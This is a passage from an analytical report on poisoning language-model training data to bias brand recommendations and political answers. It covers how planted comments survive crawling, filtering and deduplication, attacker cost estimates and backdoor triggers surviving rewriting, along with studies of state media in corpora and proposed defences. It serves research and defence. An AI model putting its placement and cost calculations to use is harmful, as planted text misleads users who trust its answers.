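No published study appears to have tested the reversal curse on product recommendations planted in pretraining data. Everything here about kettles is an inference from experiments on facts about people, family relationships and made-up comparisons.

The analogy has a weakness. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time'" describes one person, so reversing the sentence gives another true statement. But many brands make good kettles, so "Brand X makes good kettles" doesn't imply that a buyer should choose Brand X. A model trained on that sentence might not be making a mistake if it doesn't recommend Brand X.

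If the inference is right, a dose estimate for an open question should count category-first documents separately and discount brand-first documents about rivals as much as those about the company. Suppose a company plants 1,000 documents about its kettles against 2,000 that favour other brands, and only 100 of those 2,000 are category-first. The table below gives the company's share of recommendations under the frequency model.

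| Planted documents | Share if all documents count equally | Share if brand-first documents count a tenth | Share if they count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 brand-first | 33% | 26% | 0% |
| 900 brand-first, 100 category-first | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 category-first | 33% | 78% | 91% |

The same number of documents could thus have no effect or dominate the answer, depending on sentence direction. A company that publishes many pages headed by its own name might get little for its money, while a rival with a tenth as many well-placed forum answers does better. Sentence direction could also help explain why Craftsman was missing from Malthouse and colleagues' ordinary lists of cordless drills despite its size, although they didn't examine the training text.

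No one has measured how much less effective text is at changing open recommendations when it names the brand first. The loss was nearly total for invented people, but it may be much smaller for established brands and for chatbots that reason before they answer. Without that measurement, the figure of about a million planted tokens per subject can't serve as an estimate for open recommendations, because the brand experiments behind it supplied both names and the vaccine experiment named the subject in its prompts.

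## How crawling, filtering and weighting change the dose

In the experiments behind that figure, researchers put the planted text straight into the training data. An outsider can only publish it online, where a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, has to find it. Other programs then extract the page's text and keep or discard it, and the developer chooses how often the model trains on what remains. Most pages never reach the training data, but a model may train several times on those that do.

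### From published pages to a dose

The *effective dose* is the dose that a given number of published pages can be expected to produce:

effective dose = pages published × inclusion probability × copies kept × passes in training

"Copies kept" is the average number of times an included page appears in the corpus. It can exceed one because crawlers download the same page repeatedly. A pass is one use of that text in training.

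Suppose a company publishes 100,000 pages and each has a 1% chance of entering the corpus, so 1,000 get in. If the corpus keeps three copies of each and the model is trained on them for 1.5 passes, the effective dose is 4,500 documents. If a developer instead keeps one copy of each and trains once on a random half of the source, the effective dose from the same campaign is 500.

Multiplying averages like this is only a rough guide, because the factors are related. A well-written page is more likely to pass the filters, and developers are also more likely to repeat it.

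Crawling, filtering and weighting also affect competing evidence. Under the frequency model, a pipeline that removes nine-tenths of the text on both sides leaves the planted claim's share unchanged. Filtering protects the default answer if it removes a larger share of the planted text than of the competing text, or leaves too little planted text for the model to learn from.

### The HalfLife estimate

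In their HalfLife analysis, Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted as public comments is to be included in training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through software used to build Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
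|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Text extraction strips out menus, footers and other clutter, and sometimes comments. The rule-based filters reject pages that come from blocked addresses, are very short or long, or contain too many symbols or too much internal repetition. The English filter keeps pages that contain at least two very common English words and to which a language classifier gives a probability above 0.65 of being English. The quality filter scores the text and applies a different threshold for each topic. Together, these three filtering steps pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them.

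All three work on the whole page, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the text around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl. For a page that already has comments, the chance is about 4%. It may be closer to 10% if the page is in English, since the language filter probably removes mainly pages in other languages. The choice of starting point makes a large difference to the number of pages an attacker would need:

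| Planted documents wanted | Random crawled pages | Pages that already have comments |
|---|---|---|
| 250, as in the backdoor experiments | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 20,000 short comments, or about a million tokens | 15 million | 500,000 |

These numbers are probably too low. In another count of pages with comments, only 23% had a form that let visitors post without an account, and some of those sites may block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't show. The sample also contains only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and a new comment has no effect unless the crawler revisits the page after someone posts it. Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, so the estimate should be treated as a measurement of one open pipeline.

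Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 documents. The comparison is weak because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents that had already passed the filters. A planted comment is also only a small part of its page, whereas a Wikipedia document consists entirely of Wikipedia text.

They also found that advertisements that outside networks place on web pages almost never leave usable text. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Of about a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert. Running the scripts in a real browser on 10,000 pages filled most of the slots, but the adverts usually loaded inside separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little readable text came from the advertising platform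 or stray code, not from advertisers.

### What duplicate removal does to copied and reworded text

Removing duplicates can cause the largest losses. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe building Dolma 3 from 104 Common Crawl archives.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the archives | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English filters | 38.7 billion |
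| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the main training mix | 3.15 billion |

About 1.2% of the original documents reached the training mix. A distinct page was more likely than that to be included, because many of the discarded documents were extra copies of pages that stayed in.

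Exact deduplication computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per code. Changing a single character produces a different code, so this method reduces a thousand identical press releases to one but keeps slightly edited copies.

Near-duplicate removal usually relies on a method called MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so MinHash gives each document a set of values chosen so that the chance of any one matching between two documents is s. Penedo and colleagues used 14 groups of eight values and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight matched in any group:

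chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

A pair with 90% similarity is almost certain to match, one with 75% similarity matches about 77% of the time, and one with 50% similarity matches about 5% of the time. Thoroughly reworded versions share few five-word sequences, so this method treats them as separate documents.

Whole-document comparison also misses passages repeated on otherwise different pages. This is presumably why a document-level check did not affect whether Graf and colleagues' comments survived. Some developers therefore search for repeated passages as well. Ettinger and colleagues removed 14% of their remaining text this way. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, which only a search for exact passages could find.

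Meaning-based removal can catch duplicates that MinHash misses. A model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and documents with very similar lists count as duplicates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, first used MinHash to cut 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, then used meaning-based removal to reach 6.42 billion. The second step caught pages built from a template, such as salary calculators for different states, and new downloads of pages that had changed slightly.

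| Method | Identical copies | Lightly edited copies | Thoroughly reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Keeps one | Keeps all | Keeps all |
| Near-duplicate | Keeps one | Usually keeps one | Keeps nearly all |
| Meaning-based | Keeps one | Usually keeps one | May remove many |

Removing duplicates by meaning produces many errors. When Li, Zhou and colleagues checked pairs in the highest band of similarity, 37.5% were not duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a document lowered the error rate to 28% in that band, and from 85% to 44% in the lowest band they considered. Independent reviewers who make the same complaint about a printer could look much like a coordinated campaign, so a strict setting would delete honest reviews too.

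The common methods therefore reduce the dose from copied text far more than the dose from varied text. They also reduce competing evidence when it consists of copies. If a hundred newspapers print the same agency report, they may count as one document, even though a hundred separately written false articles would each be counted.

### Why repeats remain

Common Crawl revisits many pages that haven't changed. If a developer removes duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, the training data can contain a copy of the same page from every crawl.

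Penedo and colleagues left such repeats in deliberately. When they removed near-duplicates across all 96 crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained, but models trained on this text did little better than models trained on text with no duplicates removed. To find out why, they looked at a 2013 crawl that had lost about 90% of its text. A model trained on what remained did worse than one trained on what they had removed, because the remainder had more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

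Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 79 million English articles from state media in this corpus, but only 21 million when they kept one copy per web address. The average article therefore appeared nearly four times. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical, and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

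The same count for other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million. *FineWeb2* (2025), the corpus those articles came from, removed duplicates across all crawls in each language. It also offers a weighting scheme called rehydration, which restores some of the repetition by repeating documents according to how many duplicates they originally had.

An article that has been online for ten years has had many more chances to be crawled than one published last month. If duplicates are removed only within each crawl, the corpus therefore tends to contain more copies of old pages than of new ones. This probably helps established evidence against a new campaign, but it also helps old propaganda.

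Methods for removing duplicates still vary. Ettinger and colleagues first removed duplicates within each crawl, which eliminated 24% of the pages that had passed the filters, and then compared the crawls, which eliminated another 43%. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus built by checking each month's crawl for duplicates within itself and then against everything collected before. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the newest copy of each duplicate, and less than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained.

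Removing duplicates from each part of a corpus separately can miss copies that are in different parts. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), one corpus deduplicated in 16 separate parts would have lost another 45% of its documents if it had been deduplicated as a whole. Combining finished corpora can also leave duplicates. *OPEN-1B* (2026) mixed two corpora derived from Common Crawl without removing their overlap, so a page that passed both sets of filters could appear twice.

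### Quality scores and repeated sources

A quality classifier is usually a small model trained to distinguish examples of desirable text from ordinary web pages, and its score does not measure whether a text is true. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining. Li, Zhou and colleagues' filter mainly rejected garbled, fragmented or noisy text rather than text with factual errors. A false review can therefore score as well as a true one if it is equally fluent.

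Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. The developer Reflection tested two widely used open classifiers on web pages that people had labelled good or bad (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pages were chosen to be hard to classify, but the result suggests that a page's score in one pipeline is a poor guide to its score in another.

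Penedo and colleagues describe earlier corpora whose developers used Wikipedia as their standard of quality, keeping web text that statistically resembled it. Wikipedia itself could also be a sizeable part of the training data. It made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues drew on.

In Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the tokens. If an attacker could still alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, that would now be less than 0.003% of the mix. Dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives the average number of passes over each source:

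| Source in Olmo 3 | Average passes |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.7 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 2.4 |
| Computer code | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 4.5 |

Individual Common Crawl pages can differ greatly from the low average. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic and quality, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% in each topic, and repeated the best 5% up to seven times. In small-scale tests, this *upweighting* produced better models than keeping only the top-scoring pages and using them equally often. They also gave more weight to science and software, so a page about printers would probably count for less than an equally good page about programming.

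Reflection varied repetition less. It kept the best 45% of its filtered English web text and repeated it about 1.5 times on average and at most twice. OPEN-1B's developers used all their sources at the same rate. The final factor in the effective dose can therefore range from zero to seven for the same page, depending on the page's score and the developer.

Repeating a page helps less than adding new ones. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the benefit of repeating text falls quickly after the first few times.

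### When a language model rewrites the page

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of the text planted in them.

| Planted text | Share of pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
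| The claim's question-and-answer format | 34.3% |
| Trigger string for harmful replies | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |

Rewriting therefore defends well against many backdoors but poorly against untriggered poisoning. Untriggered poisoning works through the meaning of a page, which a rewriter is supposed to preserve.

If developers replace each page with one rewritten version, the dose of a planted claim falls by about a third. If they keep the original and add three rewritten versions, the model would train on about three differently worded statements of the claim for every page. Evidence on varied wording suggests this could be more effective than three identical copies. Graf and colleagues didn't train models on the rewritten pages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

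Rewriting can also turn ordinary posts into questions and answers. After the main pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Question-and-answer text made from Reddit makes up 5.9% of this. Similar text made from Wikipedia makes up 3%, or 3 billion tokens, which is more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied to the main stage. A source with a tiny share of the pretraining mix can therefore have a larger influence near the end of training, in a format that seems to help models recall facts.

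### Defences at each stage

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but did not test any of them.

*Comment-aware extraction* would remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This addresses the main weakness HalfLife exposed, which is that filters applied only to whole pages can let through a comment planted on a respectable article. Little would be lost on most news sites, but on forums and question-and-answer sites the users' posts are the content, and they may be the only source on obscure topics, such as how a discontinued printer handles thick envelopes.

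*Provenance weighting* would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would make some kinds of planted text less effective without deleting anything. But it would also penalise small sites with open comments, and it would do nothing about a company or government that publishes on its own site. Weighting by reputation instead would give more influence to whoever controls the trusted sources.

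A developer could also compare crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Some new comments will be honest, so the developer should check flagged pages more closely rather than delete them automatically. This defence requires older versions of a page, which some pipelines discard when they remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent of each set of near-duplicates, which would tend to be the version with the latest comments.

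Websites can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so better default settings there could have a wide effect. These measures leave site owners with fewer comments from real readers, while much of the benefit goes to AI developers.

An extra filter may cost little to run. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on computing to filter all 252.6 billion documents, and quality classifiers took about a quarter of the processing time. Losing good text is a more serious problem. Reflection calculated that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it chose to keep. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the usual rules kept only 33% of their documents, and 87% after they adjusted the rules to protect specialised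 material.

Losses like these could make untriggered poisoning easier on thinly covered subjects, where a few deleted pages may be most of the competing evidence. Blocking by publishers can have the same effect. Li, Haider and colleagues found that English pages from editorially independent state-funded outlets fell several-fold in crawls from late 2024, a drop they attribute to publishers opting out. Pages from state-controlled outlets changed far less. A developer who wants to protect default answers therefore has to check how much reliable text remains on a subject as well as how much planted text the filters remove.

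## What it costs to publish enough text

An attacker has to pay both to write the text and to get it into a training corpus. Language models have made the writing so cheap that its cost hardly matters. When only a small fraction of published pages reach the training data, the attacker also has to pay for the pages that don't.

### The price of a million words

In late 2026, OpenAI charges $0.50 per million tokens written by GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Graf and colleagues count 225 words as about 300 tokens, so a million words, or roughly ten novels, cost about $0.67. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists its Flash model at $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, or $0.80 and $1.60 per million words. Even with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, a million words would cost $67.

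These prices have been falling quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna model by about 80% in July, to $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs less than half that.

Alber and colleagues generated their 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for $5, and estimated that the 40,000 articles for a similar attack on Llama 2 70B would cost under $100. At 600 tokens per article, generating the two sets with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.60 and $12. These figures cover only the writing.

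Writing a comment of about 50 tokens, the length Graf and colleagues used, costs 1/400 of a cent. DeepSeek also sells a service that fetches web pages for $0.75 per thousand. At that price, loading a page costs 30 times as much as writing a comment for it, and the comment still has to be posted. Someone who runs their own crawler would pay less per page, but would also have to deal with sites that block or delete the comments.

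Revising the text further doesn't seem to help much with placement. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on whether earlier versions had passed the filters. The share that passed did not rise significantly, probably because the filters evaluate whole pages.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimates of the cost of placing content in training data. The first is for large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which contain captions and web addresses but no images, so each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

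A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, or 0.15 cents per image. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, the model trained on it misclassified the picture they had chosen in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

The buyer was paying for space and for the certainty that people would download what was put there, because the dataset is a public list of addresses to download from. Most web text for language models is distributed differently. Common Crawl distributes the text itself, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the existing archive. The new owner could only hope to be included in later crawls, like any other website owner.

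The second estimate is that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia as it appears in training data. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia, and in 2022 it copied the articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They compared this with 18 months of edits, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Of the Wikipedias they analysed in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to alter than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

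The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Six image datasets now come with a hash of each image, which lets users reject files that differ from the original. The check is optional, and it discards a lot of good data. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back to allow time for corrections from trusted editors. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits caught from 50% to 90%.

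For language models, the larger change is that Wikipedia makes up far less of Olmo 3's main training mix than of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues drew on. Even so, 6.5% of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text that Olmo 3 uses is about 160 million tokens, spread across every subject in the encyclopedia. An attacker interested in one brand could use only a tiny part of that text, because very few articles could mention the reliability of HP printers without looking odd.

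### Two campaigns at an inclusion probability of 0.13%

For comments on other people's pages, the expected number of attempts is

attempts = planted texts wanted ÷ inclusion probability

The table applies Graf and colleagues' 0.13% estimate to 250 included pages, which are enough for a backdoor, and to 10,400 short texts, the smallest number used in their brand experiment with a 1.3B model.

| | 250 included pages | 10,400 included texts |
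|---|---|---|
| Random crawled pages to try | 190,000 | 8 million |
| Pages among them that have comments | 6,300 | 260,000 |
| Writing a new comment for each of those | $0.16 | $7 |
| Fetching every page tried, at DeepSeek's price | $140 | $6,000 |

An attempt means picking a crawled page at random and trying to comment on it. The last row covers only the cost of loading the pages, so the full cost of placing text would also include posting the comments.

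The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every page with comments accepts the attacker's. If only the 23% with forms open to people without an account do, the attempts rise to about 850,000 and 35 million.
- The comment stays up until a crawler comes back for the page.
- The developer filters text as Dolma 3's developers did, and trains on each included page once.

The first case looks much easier than the second, partly because the backdoor documents were much longer. Supplying the same amount of text in 50-token comments would take 8,400 comments, which would require about 6.5 million attempts.

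Only the second case concerns a default answer, and instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The 1.3B model's corpus had 52 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 models trained on more than 32 trillion. If the number of attempts needed doesn't depend on corpus size, 8 million might still be enough. If it grows in proportion to corpus size, the attacker would need about 615 times as many, or 4.9 billion, more than twice the number of pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive.

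The same goal could therefore cost thousands of dollars or be impossible to achieve this way, at least with one comment per page in one archive.

### Publishers with their own pages

Someone who owns many websites doesn't have to find pages that accept comments and can fill whole pages with planted text. The 520,000 tokens in the second case would fill about 870 articles of 600 tokens each. If 4% of the owner's pages survived extraction and filtering, as pages with comments did in Graf and colleagues' simulation, the owner would have to publish about 22,000 articles. Generating them with GPT-6 Luna would cost $7.

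Most of the money would go to running the sites and getting them crawled. The 4% doesn't account for crawling, and a crawler may skip most of a new site that nobody links to. The owner's pages could also pass the filters more or less often than an ordinary page with comments.

A state news agency already has writers, established sites and regular visits from crawlers, and it would pay for the writers and sites even if language models didn't exist. Li, Haider and colleagues counted 21 million distinct English state-media articles in one open corpus, which gives an idea of the scale. Writing another thousand articles on a chosen subject would barely add to the agency's workload. It would mainly take staff time away from other subjects.

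A firm with one new product, by contrast, has few pages but no rival text to outweigh. It still has to publish enough for a model to learn the product's name. Chang and colleagues' results suggest a minimum of 350 appearances in a 32-trillion-token corpus. If 4% of pages survive into the corpus, that would take roughly 9,000 pages, although shops and reviewers might supply some of them by repeating the firm's description.

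The firm may not need to pay for any of this if chatbots search the web. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. He cited a championship that doesn't exist, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating his claim. An effect this fast almost certainly came from live search, not from training data as the post's title suggests. A similar page about a new product could start to affect chatbots' answers the next day.

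### Delay and uncertainty as costs

An attack on the weights takes effect only when a developer trains and releases a new model. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Luna by 30 July 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives 16 February as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training data is meant to run, so a comment posted in March was too late for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April, so that model could have learned from the comment if a crawler had collected it by then and OpenAI had used that crawl. A manufacturer that replaces its printers every year or two might find that its campaign takes effect just as the product is being withdrawn from sale.

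The attacker also doesn't know the inclusion probability for a commercial model. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) calls it an "often unjustified assumption" that attackers can manipulate training data, since large developers typically don't disclose their datasets. If the probability is 0.13% and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the attacker can allow for bad luck by making 213,000 attempts instead of 190,000, which gives a 95% chance of at least 250 inclusions. But if the developer's filters let through only a tenth as much, those 213,000 attempts produce only about 28. The attempts probably aren't independent either, because a single new filter that detects the campaign's wording could remove nearly everything.

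Detection is a particular problem for anyone promoting a brand, because the planted text names the company that benefits. If site owners find thousands of comments praising the same HP printer, they will probably suspect HP, even if a dealer or a rival posted them. The developer might then discard honest praise of HP along with the planted comments. Someone installing a gibberish backdoor doesn't face this risk, because nothing in the text identifies who wanted it.

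Even after a new model comes out, the attacker has no good way to tell whether the money was well spent. Common Crawl's archives are public, so anyone can check whether it collected a page, but outsiders can't see which pages a commercial developer kept. If the chatbot recommends HP more often, that may be because HP's printers improved. If it doesn't, the planted text may have been left out of the corpus, been too small in volume or lost its effect in post-training. The attacker can't tell which of these happened, and each would call for a different next step.

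Many companies could afford to test their text on a small model first. Graf and colleagues' training run for a 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. Such a test would be a poor guide to a commercial chatbot, though, because instruction tuning removed more of the planted preference from their larger models than from their smaller ones.

These risks matter most to a company that publishes text only to influence models, because it loses its whole investment if the attempt fails. A state news agency still reaches its human readers, so it can keep publishing for years without knowing whether any model has learned from its articles.

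## Propaganda and state media on the open web

State news agencies were publishing on the web long before anyone trained chatbots on it, so models have already learned from some of their articles. Researchers can therefore compare the laboratory results with the effects of real propaganda, although nobody recorded how much of it the models were trained on and there is no clean baseline. Some researchers have looked for propaganda in training corpora and tested its effect on the weights. Many others have tested chatbots that search the web, whose answers reveal little about what is in the weights.

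### Chinese state media in a training corpus

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough investigation so far, with six connected studies. The researchers first searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from web crawls, for state-coordinated media. They counted articles as state-coordinated if China's Publicity Department had scripted them or if they came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Chinese Communist Party.

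A page on the project's site, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains how the researchers matched documents to state articles. They split each document into five-word sequences and scored their similarity to the sequences in the state articles from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match. If two documents are the same length and neither repeats a sequence, a score of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences, so a page could qualify by quoting a few paragraphs of a state article.

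About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The rate was far higher for documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and it peaked at 24% for those that mention the party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee. The overall rate is well above the highest poison share in the brand experiments, which was 0.1%, but it applies only to Chinese documents and covers every subject on which the state publishes.

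The share of documents that contain state text is about 41 times the share that come from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

State text spreads widely. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing passing through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. Li, Haider and colleagues attributed only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2 to state media, but they counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. The corpora differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the eightfold gap suggests that a developer who removed only those sites would leave most of the state-coordinated text in place.

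The contents of CulturaX don't show what data commercial developers used. To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general Chinese web text. This is evidence that the models memorised some of the phrases, but a model can memorise a slogan without its answers favouring the government that wrote it.

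### Further pretraining on scripted articles

Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on scripted articles. They compared its answers with those of an instruction-tuned version without the extra pretraining. After 6,400 articles, the model gave the more favourable of the two answers to nearly 80% of Chinese prompts about China's leaders, institutions and politics. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

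In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model said it is, but after the extra training, the model said China is a democratic country.

According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the project's site, scripted articles had the strongest effect, but further pretraining on Chinese text from CulturaX or on unscripted articles from state-controlled media also made the answers more favourable. Part of the shift was therefore not due to the scripted articles. A model trained on CulturaX is a better baseline than one with no extra pretraining, although CulturaX contains some state-coordinated text too. Against that baseline, the effect of the scripted articles would be smaller than the 80% suggests.

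The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. A slight change of tone in most answers could produce the same figure as a complete reversal.

The 6,400-document dose is hard to compare with those in the pretraining experiments. It was apparently the smallest amount the researchers measured, so fewer documents might have been enough. But the articles were added after all of Llama 2's original pretraining, without other text mixed in, and the researchers advise caution because recently added documents have more influence. Llama 2 had also trained mostly on English, so the articles had relatively little Chinese text to outweigh. On the other hand, the articles covered a country's whole political system, while most laboratory doses concerned a single claim or pair of brands.

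The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, which share many tokens with Chinese. A campaign in one language could therefore influence answers in another, though probably less than in its own.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to China's government when answering in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues had nine annotators compare pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users and with prompts about Russia and North Korea.

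They then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. According to the project's *Cross-National Audit* page, each model answered about 135 political questions per country, once in English and once in the country's language. After translation, a second model judged which answer was more favourable to the leader or institution in question. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference between the languages.

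The original audit used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. Waight and colleagues have since repeated it with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and report that the findings hold. The repeat leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, although refusing to discuss a leader could itself suit the government. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the results for DeepSeek's model cover a much more selective set of answers.

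These audits probably reflect the models' weights, because the researchers queried the newer models through an API that normally doesn't search the web. But the audits can't show that state articles caused the difference, because countries with little press freedom also differ from other countries in what ordinary citizens write, how much text exists in their languages and perhaps how well post-training works in those languages.

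Censorship makes the cause even harder to isolate. Under the frequency model, a government can raise its share of the text by publishing more or by stopping others from publishing. A country that jails critical journalists reduces the competing evidence without adding any documents, and the audit would then find the same pattern in that country's language.

The pattern can arise without anyone intending to influence models. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments tried to do so in the past, and most of this text was presumably written for human readers. The further pretraining experiment is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training data and measured the result. It makes the proposed explanation plausible for the commercial models, but it doesn't show how much of their behaviour that explanation accounts for.

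### How blocking crawlers can create a data void

Independent publishers can also unintentionally reduce the competing evidence by blocking crawlers from their sites. Li, Haider and colleagues tracked this in WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb2. They used a database that rates state-run and state-funded outlets by how much the government controls them, and which classes the BBC as independent and Russia's RT as controlled.

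Among English state-media pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media also became a smaller part of the web crawls. Multiplying the two sets of shares gives the controlled outlets' share of the crawls, which grew proportionally less, if it grew at all.

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
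| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share of all pages barely changed between those years, while the independent outlets' share nearly vanished. The rise to 93% came in two steps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Then, from late 2024, the number from independent outlets dropped, which the researchers attributed to opt-outs.

Some of the change comes from how the outlets were labeled. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled outlets' share rises from 33% to 82%. The independent outlets' share of all English pages still falls about sevenfold.

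Suppose 40 pages from controlled outlets and 60 from independent ones answer a question about a border dispute. Under the frequency model, the controlled outlets' account has a 40% share. If opt-outs remove 50 of the independent pages from the training corpus, that share rises to 80%, although the controlled outlets have published nothing new. In this way, a question with a reasonable amount of reliable coverage on the web can become a data void in the corpus.

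The void would be largest for recent events, because older crawls still contain what independent outlets published before they opted out. It may also be smaller than the figures indicate, because the dataset excludes private newspapers and a study of public crawls would miss articles that developers buy directly from publishers. Publishers that want payment have a good reason to block crawlers, so asking them to fill the void for free is a poor solution.

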